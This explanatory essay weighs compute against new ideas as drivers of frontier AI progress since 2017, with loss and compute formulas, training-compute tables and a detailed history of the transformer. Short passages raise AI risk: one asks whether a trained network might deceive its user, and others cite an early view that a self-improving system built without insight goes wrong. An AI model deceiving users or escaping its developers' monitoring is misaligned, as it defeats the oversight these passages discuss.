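# Compute or ideas: what drove frontier AI progress since 2017

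## What counts as compute and what counts as an idea

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. Since about 2018, most of them have been large language models, neural networks trained on enormous collections of text to predict what comes next. In 2012 the best language models struggled to form coherent sentences; GPT-4, which the American company OpenAI released in 2023, outperforms most students on the SAT, a college entrance test, according to MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL). People disagree about what caused this rapid improvement. Some credit the increasing amounts of computing power that companies applied to existing methods. Others credit inventions, and think the same computing power would have achieved far less without them.

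Compute is easier to define than ideas, because one can count arithmetic operations. People use "idea" to mean several different things, which causes much of the disagreement.

### How a language model learns

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers through a long series of multiplications and additions. Text enters as a list of numbers, and at each stage the network combines the list with its own numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters. They start out random, so the first outputs are nonsense, and training adjusts them to improve the outputs.

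The first and usually largest stage of training is pretraining. Software cuts a huge body of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then looks up the token that really came next and computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to it. A probability of one half costs 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred costs 4.6, and certainty in the right token costs nothing. The average penalty over $T$ tokens is the loss:

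$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p$ is the probability the network assigns to it given all the tokens before it. A lower loss is better. Some researchers instead quote perplexity, $e^L$. A loss of 3 corresponds to a perplexity of about 20, which means the network's prediction is about as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens.

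A procedure called gradient descent brings the loss down. Calculus gives, for every parameter at once, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter grew slightly. The program then moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $\nabla L$ for the rates of change and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Training then repeats the process with another batch of text, and for recent models it continues through trillions of tokens. The network acquires grammar, history and arithmetic to the extent that they help it predict, without anyone writing them in.

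*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, attributes the intelligence of modern AI to "a much simpler and less interpretable process", the training of a predictor on a very large body of data. In Pachocki's view, the specialised techniques that might seem from a distance to make up modern AI mostly harness that intelligence.

Post-training is all the training a model receives after pretraining. It includes practice on examples of instructions and good answers, training on human judgements of which answer is better, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program strengthens whatever led to a high score. Kaplan (2026) is chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems,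 write code and be helpful, honest and harmless, and pretraining loss does not measure any of this.

Models with almost the same pretraining loss can differ widely in capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's article, lists three OpenAI models with losses of 0.904, 0.904 and 0.902. On a broad index of capability, GPT-4o scores 127, o1 scores 142.5 and o3 scores 149. Since the three predict text about equally well, the difference must come from what happened after pretraining, including the longer reasoning that o1 and o3 write out before they answer. GPT-4.5 predicts text better than all three, with a loss of 0.876, but it scored 137, less than o1 and o3.

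A drop in loss also reveals little about its cause. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examined OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same held-out sample of the company's code. Loss (the logarithm of perplexity) has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. More computation, a better network design or better training text could produce such a drop. Telling these causes apart requires knowing at least how much computation went into training.

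### Counting the arithmetic

The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP: one addition or one multiplication of two numbers. Compute is the number of such operations that it takes to train a model or to run it. For training there is a common shortcut, which Info Data's *Quanta matematica serve per addestrare un’intelligenza artificiale?* (2026) sets out:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

$N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of tokens the network processes, including repeats. The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The formula needs a correction for networks that use only some of their parameters on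 each token.

Companies often keep $N$ and $D$ secret. Estimators then multiply the number of chips by the length of the run in seconds, by each chip's theoretical operations per second, and by the fraction of that speed it achieves. Most published figures for recent models are estimates made by one of these two methods. The figures in the table come from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable AI models, except for the last row, which comes from *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale* (Bhatia, 2026), an Italian translation of a New York Times article.

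| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of the 2017 transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (Google) | September 2016 | 6.6 × 10²¹ | 890 |
| Transformer (Google) | June 2017 | 7.4 × 10¹⁸ | 1 |
| GPT-1 (OpenAI) | June 2018 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 2.4 |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 260 |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 42,000 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 million |
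| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 68 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 2026 | nearly 10²⁷ | about 130 million |

The second digit of these numbers is unreliable. For GPT-2, Bhatia gives 5 × 10²¹ FLOP, more than twice the figure in the table, although the article's numbers also come originally from Epoch AI. A difference of that size hardly matters in a comparison that spans eight orders of magnitude.

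The starting point matters much more. The first transformer, the network design behind nearly all later language models, was trained with little compute. The year before, Google had used about 890 times as much to train GNMT, a translation system with an older design. Training compute grew about 130 million times from the first transformer to GPT-6 Astra, but only about 150,000 times from GNMT. The larger figure includes the years it took transformer training runs to reach the amount of compute already used for older designs.

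A growth rate across many models avoids some of this trouble. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026) reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown five times a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000 times in all. Developers used more chips at once, ran them for longer and bought better ones. Most of the growth came from higher spending. The cost of training has risen about 3.5 times a year, while a dollar spent on chips has bought about 1.5 times as much performance each year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives a little over five, which is consistent with the growth in compute, though they may not cover quite the same years.

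The largest training run of a year is a poor guide to the typical one. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, many of them far less, and that this was true even of some that had advanced the frontier. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report, carried his statement. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a comment on the forum LessWrong, relays that the figure includes post-training. So at least one leading company has competed with a tenth or less of the compute used for GPT-6 Astra. Something other than the size of the run must make up the difference, and whether it counts as an idea depends on how one defines the word.

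### Four things called insight

A newsletter essay from Epoch AI points out that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 do not look very different as algorithms. Both are transformers that learn by predicting the next token. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released almost six years after GPT-2, in December 2024, uses only part of its network on any given token and has newer variants of several components. Data preparation also changed in those years, from raw web pages to heavily filtered and partly machine-written text. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V3 took about 1,800 times as much compute as GPT-2.

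Two people can agree on all of these facts and still disagree about whether the field needed new insight after 2019, because they mean different things by "insight". One means a discovery about intelligence, or at least about why this kind of training works, and finds none, since the design and the objective stayed the same while the budget grew. The other counts every change that made the model better for the same money, and can name six years of such inventions.

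A new method is a network design or training procedure that people had not used before, at least not for this purpose. The Epoch AI essay gives two examples: the switch from LSTMs (an older type of network that processes text one token after another) to transformers, and OpenAI's first reasoning models.

Engineering is the work of making a method run at the desired scale, and histories of AI tend to skip it. Suppose two teams have the same ten thousand chips and the same network design, but one gets 20% of the chips' theoretical speed and the other gets 40%. In the same number of weeks, the second team trains with twice the compute, without having invented a new kind of AI. A team that cannot keep thousands of chips supplied with data, or restart a run after a failure, may fail to produce a model even if its method is excellent.

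A new method and the engineering behind it together make up knowledge of the method, which means knowing a procedure that reliably produces a capable model. Researchers can have this knowledge without a theory of the method, which would explain why the procedure works. Such a theory would have to explain, for instance, why reducing the loss on ordinary text should leave a network able to write software. Scaling laws, the fitted formulas that relate loss to compute, model size or amount of data, do not explain this. Kaplan notes that researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Such forecasts can be good without a theory, as tide tables were for centuries before Newton explained the tides.

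Understanding a model means knowing what one particular trained network has learned and how it will behave in situations nobody has tried. A company can read any of the several hundred billion parameters in its own model, but reading them is not enough to understand the network. A theory of the training method would not necessarily provide that understanding either. Someone could know exactly why gradient descent finds networks that predict well and still be unable to tell whether a particular network will deceive its user.

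Data falls between the two categories. Filtering text takes thought, sometimes a lot of it, but doesn't change the network or the update rule. Most attempts to measure the contribution of ideas include improvements in data. They define algorithmic progress as a fall over time in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance, and cleaner data reduces that compute just as a better network does. For this reason, "algorithmic progress" is probably a misnomer, according to the Epoch AI essay. Researchers can also measure a single improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which compute would have to grow to match it.

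### The premise at issue

Whether compute or ideas drove progress matters beyond the history of the field because it bears on an argument about risk. One premise of that argument is that if capability follows from compute and simple methods, developers can produce it before anyone understands it. A developer could then build a very capable system by spending more on a known procedure, and learn only afterwards, if at all, what the system would do.

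People who run frontier laboratories treat the possibility that AI capability will outpace understanding as a practical matter. According to Kaplan's summary, Pachocki has proposed that each company adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a set milestone.

The natural reply is that progress did need ideas, and that people who have to invent something usually come to understand it. The strength of this reply depends on what kind of insight progress required. Views that stress compute, such as Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson" and the scaling hypothesis, can draw on the same list of models and dates as views that stress invention. Deciding between them therefore requires examining individual episodes, from the 2017 transformer to Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model.

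For each advance, we can ask what was new, how much compute it needed before it mattered, and what anyone understood about why it worked. The new element may be a method, a piece of engineering, or simply the willingness to pay for a larger run. Some inventions help on a single chip, while others do little until the run is a thousand times larger and can sit unused for years until somebody can afford it. The question of why an advance worked has to be asked separately about the method and the finished model, since the inventors may have had a good explanation for one and very little for the other.

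## Two readings of the record: no insight needed, or ideas at every step

The no-insight reading of AI progress is that scaling known, simple methods was enough, while the ideas reading is that progress depended on specific inventions. Hardly anyone holds either view in its pure form, and most of the texts people quote for one include some concession to the other.

### The argument from scale

A month after GPT-2 came out, Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, published *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay about a mistake he thought AI researchers kept repeating. He points out that the available computation hardly changes over the few years of a typical research project, so the quickest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the task. Over decades, though, computation gets far cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake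 those that rely on built-in human knowledge.

One of Sutton's examples is the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. About twenty years later, Go programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In a 1970s speech recognition competition, entrants that built in knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract lost to hidden Markov models, a statistical method that did much more computation. Sutton concludes that researchers should build in only general methods of discovery, and he names search and learning as two that seem to scale without limit.

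All of these histories also contain inventions. Somebody had to devise hidden Markov models and self-play, and Sutton himself writes that massive computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use". The networks that replaced hand-designed vision systems kept convolution, the idea of applying the same small filter at every position in an image. So the essay is better evidence about which ideas last than about whether the field needed ideas. It is also retrospective. Someone who fully accepted it in 2019 would have known to prefer general methods, but not that next-token prediction was the one to spend heavily on.

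The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen made that more specific case in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (Gwern, 2020), after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The hypothesis is that simple neural units and learning rules produce intelligence when trained on varied enough data at a large enough scale. Gwern explains why text prediction alone might be enough by tracing the fall in a model's loss, measured in bits per character. The loss is one bit when the model gives the right character a probability of one half.

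A predictor that guesses at random has a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning how often each letter and the space occur brings the loss to about 5, learning spelling brings it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to appear together brings it to a little under 3. At about 2 bits, sentences start to make sense. People score around 0.7. The later improvements are tiny but require much more knowledge. In Gwern's example, always choosing correctly between "he" and "she" after a name, instead of guessing, would lower a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character. Gwern estimated that models still trailed people by more than 0.4 bits. To close that gap, a network has to learn a great many things, such as how to keep track of which characters in a story are still alive and what a freezer does to ice cream.

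A network could in principle get some of this by memorising, but Gwern suggests that storage space prevents it. A list of tens of thousands of sums takes up less of a network than a procedure for adding, so early in training the network memorises. But no network can list every sum on the internet, and with enough data the general procedure takes up less space than the list. Gwern admits to having found the broader argument about prediction unconvincing before GPT-3. The argument did not rule out that a network would need more text than exists, or that it would stall at surface patterns. Gwern also knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively where the new abilities would appear. Support for the hypothesis came from results, and there was no theory that could have forecast them.

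In Gwern's strong form of the hypothesis, "once we find a scalable architecture like self-attention or convolutions", researchers can simply train ever larger networks and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge. Self-attention is the central operation of the transformer, so the condition includes the invention that someone who credits ideas would put first.

Gwern thinks the condition was easy to meet, because recurrent networks such as LSTMs "probably would've worked" and the transformer mostly brought efficiency. But Gwern adds that large recurrent networks are much more expensive to train and harder to spread over many machines. A lot depends on how much more expensive they are. If compute grows fivefold a year, as it has since 2020, making up a threefold difference would take about eight months, and a thousandfold difference more than four years. This assumes investors would have kept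 paying for larger runs without the transformer's results.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had written down a similar view before either essay, in a document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". He dates it to 2017, though he also recalls that GPT-1 had just come out, which would make it 2018. In *Dario Amodei* (Patel, 2026), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he restated it and said he still holds it. Clever techniques don't matter very much, in his view, and only about seven things do:

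- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- an objective that keeps working as everything else grows
- normalisation and conditioning, two related items that keep the calculation numerically stable in a very large network

Of the factors Amodei lists, only raw compute and length of training are about the amount of arithmetic. A scalable objective is an idea, and he names just two kinds, next-token prediction and reinforcement learning towards a goal. Keeping a large network stable also takes invention. But he rejects the belief that each new ability needs its own new method, as when researchers in 2017 worked on reasoning separately from language models.

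By 2026 he saw reinforcement learning following the same pattern as pretraining. Scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. He was less sure in 2019, when he first saw the scaling results and put the chance that they would lead where he hoped at about 50%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, draw a warning from the same history in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Its chapter "Grown, Not Crafted" contrasts modern AI, in which gradient descent sets the parameters, with traditional software, which engineers write by hand. The phrase describes how a model gets its contents, though people often cite it in support of the no-insight reading. Models could be grown in this sense even if every improvement in the training method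 had needed a brilliant idea, just as a farmer can grow a variety of wheat that took a century of careful breeding.

### The argument from ideas

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, was its chief scientist until 2024, and now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence. In November 2025 he told Patel that 2012 to 2020 had been an age of research and roughly 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling. In the research years people tinkered until something interesting happened. Pretraining then gave companies a recipe in which more data and compute reliably produced a better model, and they preferred this to paying researchers to look for new ideas, which was much riskier. But the supply of text is finite, and Sutskever doesn't believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. He expects a second age of research, "just with big computers".

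In support, Sutskever points to how little hardware the important ideas took. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that helped start the deep learning boom, trained on two graphics processors (GPUs). The experiments in the original transformer paper used at most 64 GPUs, which he equates to about two 2025 GPUs. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had confirmed it at larger and larger scales, and Sutskever agreed. Confirming the transformer's importance therefore took much more compute than discovering it.

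Sutskever has also explained the rise of deep learning in a way that fits the other reading. Gwern quotes him as saying that the ideas were all there, and that the field lacked data, compute and the conviction that the combination would work. The two accounts are compatible if the bottleneck changed over time. Sutskever told Patel that researchers in the 1990s had good ideas but computers too small to demonstrate them, whereas by 2025 there were "more companies than ideas".

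Three days after the interview came out, Sutskever softened his position. According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), he clarified that scaling would keep delivering improvements without stalling, but "something important" would still be missing. His doubt about a hundredfold increase remains untested, because GPT-6 Astra took only about twice the training compute of Grok 4, which came out a few months before he spoke.

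Sutskever thinks models lack the human ability to learn a great deal from a few examples. Amodei accepts that this gap exists, since models train on trillions of tokens and nobody hears or reads trillions of words, but he guesses that it doesn't matter. A person starts with a brain that evolution has already shaped, while a model starts from random numbers, so he places pretraining somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning. Sutskever grants that evolution may explain why people learn to see and move so easily, but he points out that people also learn mathematics and programming from little data, and those skills are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He infers that humans have a better learning method, which researchers could find. He declined to describe his own ideas about it. Both men run companies whose strategies depend on their being right about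 this.

DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, took the need for ideas more literally, according to Gwern's 2020 description. He wrote that its researchers thought they had to "find the right algorithms" and would reproduce the mammalian brain roughly one module at a time. More compute would help them search, and each module could be very large, but people would still have to invent and tune every one. Gwern was a critic trying to explain why DeepMind had not built GPT-3 while OpenAI, with less money, had bet on size.

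Sutton is unsure whether language models are an example of his lesson. In *Richard Sutton* (Patel, 2025), he grants that they use massive computation but says they are also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge, since they learn from what people wrote. In that respect they resemble the systems in his examples that improved with added human knowledge until methods that learned for themselves overtook them. He argues that a language model learns what a person would say and has no goal in the world that would let it discover it was wrong.

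Patel asked why developers couldn't start with a language model and add learning from experience, since models trained this way had already reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to planning than to learning how the physical world behaves. He said that starting from human knowledge isn't a bad plan in principle, but in practice it has always turned out badly because people get locked into it. Sutton still expects compute to win through reinforcement learning, a method that already exists, and he thinks the industry is scaling something else.

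### What Yudkowsky claimed in 2008

Seventeen years before the book with Soares, Yudkowsky was debating with the economist Robin Hanson how advanced AI would arrive. One of his contributions, *Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2008), lists five proposals for building AI:

1. Buy a supercomputer that matches the brain's operations per second and run the best neural network algorithms on it.
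2. Wait for the internet to become complex enough to turn intelligent.
3. Program in a huge number of common-sense facts.
4. Copy the brain from detailed scans.
5. Rerun evolution on an enormous computer.

Yudkowsky wrote that all five are ways of believing that one can build an AI without understanding how intelligence works. He added that such a belief "is not necessarily false!" and that copying the brain or rerunning evolution would eventually work, given enough resources. He did not say the same of neural networks on a big computer, the proposal closest to what companies later did.

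The essay argues that people who lack insight don't know enough to justify expecting success. Yudkowsky also thought it hard in practice to build a flying machine knowing only that birds somehow fly; the builder needs the concept of lift. On safety, he argued that someone who built an AI without understanding it could not predict any good outcome.

Four days later he published a list of his positions, including "Architecture is mostly about deep insights", where architecture meant most of what makes a mind intelligent. He also wrote that the default way for AI to go wrong was for researchers "with shallow insights" to build a system that then improves itself. So even in 2008 he thought people might build a dangerous AI without deep understanding, though they would need that understanding to build a safe one.

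Hanson replied that some systems are a mass of details that people have to master one by one, and that AI's record of powerful insights was not encouraging. He thought AI would need a vast amount of content, and he called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right mathematical architecture. Language models do absorb an immense amount of human content, as Hanson expected, but they learn it from fairly raw text through a general learning rule, so they fit neither man's view well.

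Readers still dispute whether deep learning refuted Yudkowsky. His critics take the passage about flight to mean that capable AI would require a theory of intelligence comparable to aerodynamics, and it did not. They point to the Montgolfier brothers, who flew their balloon despite believing that smoke, rather than heat, lifted it. They also cite other essays from the period, in which Yudkowsky scorned people who expected neural networks to become intelligent because they resemble brains.

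His defenders answer that he was attacking a bad argument for neural networks, which doesn't require rejecting its conclusion. In the essay's opening dialogue, a man praises neural networks for solving problems in ways that nobody understands. Yudkowsky doesn't deny that they solve them, but replies that not knowing how your AI works is bad. Some defenders add that gradient descent needed enormous amounts of data and compute, which is roughly what one would expect from building something without understanding it.

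The critics are right about capability. Yudkowsky never wrote that neural networks could not work, but he presented the lack of a theory as a serious practical obstacle, and developers overcame it with large budgets and extensive trial and error. The success of deep learning does not refute his separate claim that nobody can predict the behaviour of an AI they don't understand.

### What each reading predicts

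The two readings differ mainly on whether the older method would have caught up with more compute, or whether the new idea would have worked without the extra compute. Researchers can't observe what would have happened, but they can approximate it by training old and new designs with equal compute, or by applying a later technique to an earlier model. The table lists what one would expect under each reading in six cases.

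| Case | No-insight reading | Ideas reading |
|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | Recurrent networks reach similar results with an affordable amount of extra compute | Recurrent networks level off, or need far more compute than anyone could buy |
| GPT-2 and GPT-3 (2019 to 2020) | New abilities appear when a nearly unchanged design gets larger | The abilities depend on changes in method as well as size |
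| Chinchilla (2022), DeepMind's study of how to divide compute between model size and data | A better division saves an amount that a somewhat larger budget would have covered | Without the correction, larger budgets bring much less than they should |
| Instruction tuning and human feedback (2017 to 2022) | Training brings out abilities that the pretrained model already had | Training adds abilities that more pretraining would not have supplied |
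| Reasoning models (2024 to 2026) | Old reinforcement learning methods start to work once the pretrained model is strong enough | The decisive step is a new method, which would also have helped weaker models |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | The jump in capability is about as large as the increase in compute would suggest | The jump is much larger than that |

When an invention becomes more valuable in larger training runs, the gain depends on both the idea and the compute, so the credit can't be cleanly divided between them.

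Evidence that progress needed ideas at every step would also not show that anyone understood the result. Sutskever describes the age of research as people trying one thing after another until something interesting happened. A method found this way can be indispensable even if nobody can explain why it works. The ideas reading would count against the risk premise only if the inventors knew why their methods worked, ideally well enough to predict what the resulting model would do.

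## The transformer (2017): an invention whose value grew with scale

Before 2017, most neural networks for text were recurrent, and the most successful kind was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which dates from 1997. As a recurrent network reads, it keeps a list of numbers called the hidden state, and every new token changes that list:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $h_t$ is the hidden state after reading it. To compute $h_{100}$ the network needs $h_{99}$, which requires $h_{98}$, and so on back to the first token. This makes training slow, because a GPU gets its speed from doing thousands of multiplications at once, which it can do only when none of them depends on another's result. Developers can train on several passages at once, but all of them have to fit in the chip's memory, which holds fewer long passages than short ones.

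Recurrence also makes connections between words harder to learn the further apart the words are, because more steps of the calculation separate them. If the first word of a passage affects how to predict the sixtieth, gradient descent has to learn this through a chain of dozens of updates to the network's state.

### Attention before the transformer

Attention, the transformer's central operation, predates the transformer. In 2014, neural translation systems had two recurrent parts: an encoder that compressed the source sentence into one fixed-length list of numbers, and a decoder that wrote the translation from that list. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this list was too small for long sentences. Their attention mechanism gave the decoder, for each word it wrote, a weighted average of the encoder's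 hidden states for all the source words, with weights that the network learned to compute.

Attention improved translation a lot. On English to French, it raised the BLEU score, which measures on a scale from 0 to 100 how much a translation's word sequences overlap with those of human translations, from 17.82 to 26.75. One test sentence ended by explaining that a doctor may admit patients because of his status as a health care worker. The system without attention got this ending wrong, writing that it depended on his state of health. A year later, *Effective Approaches to Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (Luong, Pham and Manning, 2015) reported gains of up to 5.0 points on translation between English and German.

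Both groups added attention to a recurrent network, which still had to process words in order. By 2017 other researchers had used self-attention, in which attention links the words of a single text to each other, for reading comprehension and summarisation, and a few had tried attention without recurrence. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) credited this work and went further, building a whole translation system in which self-attention replaced recurrence entirely. They called it the transformer.

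### How attention works

Each token enters a transformer layer as a list of numbers, or vector. The network multiplies it by three learned matrices to get three new vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query represents what information would be useful at this position, the key represents what the position has to offer, and the value is the information that other positions receive from it. With the queries, keys and values of all the tokens stacked as the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$, the whole operation is

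$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^T}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

where $d_k$ is the length of each query and key.

We can compute the output for "herself" in the sentence "Mary saw herself". We assume that the vectors have four numbers, so $d_k = 4$, and that the query for "herself" is (2, 0, 1, 0). The keys and values in the table are invented; in a real model they result from training.

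| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by √4 | Exponential | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | (1, 1, 2, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (10, 0) |
| saw | (0, 2, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (0, 10) |
| herself | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (4, 4) |

The score in the third column is a dot product, which multiplies the query and the key number by number and adds the results. For "Mary" this gives 2×1 + 0×1 + 1×2 + 0×0 = 4. Attention divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k}$, which is 2. Softmax then raises $e$ to the power of each result and divides by the total, 11.11, so that the weights are positive and add up to one. The output is the weighted average of the values, about (7.6, 1.9). Two thirds of the weight is on "Mary", the word "herself" refers to.

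Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by $\sqrt{d_k}$ to keep them from getting too large. If the numbers in the queries and keys vary independently with a variance of one, their dot product has a variance of $d_k$. The original model used vectors of 64 numbers, so without the division, scores would typically differ by 8 or more. A gap of 8 makes one word's weight $e^8$, or about 3,000, times another's, so softmax would put nearly all the weight on one word. Small changes to the parameters would then barely change the output, which would give gradient descent little information about how to improve them.

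The parallelism comes from $QK^T$. For three words it is a grid of nine dot products, and none of them needs the result of another, so a GPU can compute the entire grid at once. The same is true for a thousand words. During training the program has the full passage, so the network can predict every token in it simultaneously. To keep the network from copying the answer, the program sets the scores for all later positions to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. The layers still run one after another, but their number doesn't depend on the length of the passage. Attention also connects any two words in one step, however far apart they are in the text. A trained transformer still has to generate text token by token.

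The grid's drawback is that it grows with the square of the passage's length. An attention layer takes on the order of $n^2 d$ operations for $n$ tokens and vectors of length $d$, while a recurrent layer takes $n d^2$. With vectors of 512 numbers, attention needs about a tenth as much arithmetic as recurrence for a 50-token sentence, but about 16 times as much for an 8,000-token passage.

Attention alone ignores word order, so the network adds a pattern of sine waves to the input to mark each position. Each layer runs several attention heads in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. After attention, a small ordinary network called the feed-forward block processes each position separately. A deep stack of these layers is easier to train because shortcuts add each block's input to its output and another step keeps the numbers in a stable range.

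### What it achieved in 2017

Vaswani and colleagues trained a base model for 12 hours and a big model for three and a half days, both on one machine with eight GPUs. The table shows some of their results and their estimates of training compute. An ensemble combines the predictions of several separately trained models.

| System | English–German BLEU | English–French BLEU | FLOP, English–German | FLOP, English–French |
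|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNMT (recurrent) | 24.6 | 39.92 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S (convolutional) | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| GNMT ensemble | 26.30 | 41.16 | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

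On English to German, the base model beat the best ensemble with about a twenty-third of its compute. The big transformer used the same compute as GNMT on that task and scored 3.8 points higher. The systems also differed in other ways, so the gain wasn't all due to attention. Dropout, an older technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, alone added 1.2 points to the base model's score. On English to French, the big model's lead was small. One passage of the paper gives its score as 41.0, which would put it just below the older ensembles.

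These compute figures are probably too high for the transformer. They assume that each GPU sustained 9.5 trillion operations a second, close to the hardware's maximum, and Epoch AI's estimate of 7.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP is about a third of the figure for the big model. For GNMT, Epoch AI's estimate is the higher one. Epoch AI's estimates imply that GNMT used about 890 times as much compute as the transformer, while the figures from Vaswani and colleagues imply that even the GNMT ensemble used only about 48 times as much.

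The transformer needed very little compute to be useful. After half a day of training on eight chips, it beat the best existing systems at English-to-German translation.

### Would LSTMs have caught up?

Gwern said recurrent networks "probably would've worked" but did not estimate how much extra compute they would have needed. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) do so in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, an MIT study that appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. They trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and modern transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text, tuning learning rates separately for each design. They trained each model on 40 tokens per parameter, so the largest runs used roughly 1 to 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule.

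They then fitted a curve to the best loss each design reached at each level of compute $C$:

$$L_{\text{transformer}} = 1.9 + 86.2\,C^{-0.093} \qquad L_{\text{LSTM}} = 1.9 + 39.7\,C^{-0.067}$$

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.9, because nobody can fully predict what a person will write next. The exponents determine how fast the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At 2017 compute levels the gap is about 77 times, somewhat above the earlier estimates of 20 to 60 times that they cite.

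The gap widens because, to match the transformer's loss, the LSTM's compute has to grow as the transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. Each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute therefore requires about 24 times more compute for the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues also tested a transformer with several components changed back to early versions, and its exponent was 0.089, almost the same as the modern transformer's 0.093. The steeper curve therefore seems to come from the original switch away from LSTMs and hardly at all from later refinements.

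If compute grows fivefold a year, a 77-fold gap corresponds to a delay of about two years and eight months. The delay would then keep growing, since each further year of transformer progress would take LSTMs nearly 17 months. These estimates count only the amount of arithmetic. LSTMs also do their arithmetic more slowly, since each step must wait for the previous one, so the real delay would have been longer.

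All of this depends on extrapolating two lines far beyond the data. A loss of 5.3 is a perplexity of about 200, so the models in the experiment were very weak. GPT-3 has about 6,000 times as many parameters as the largest of them. The study's estimate of a 352-fold gap between LSTMs and early transformers is for about 10²² FLOP, the compute of notable models in 2023. The largest runs in the experiment used nearly five orders of magnitude less. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction, their estimate of the total gain in training efficiency by 2023, most of which comes from the switch from LSTMs to transformers, ranged from 485 to 35,860 times. Their central estimate has also changed, from 6,930 times in the conference abstract to 3,360 in the current text.

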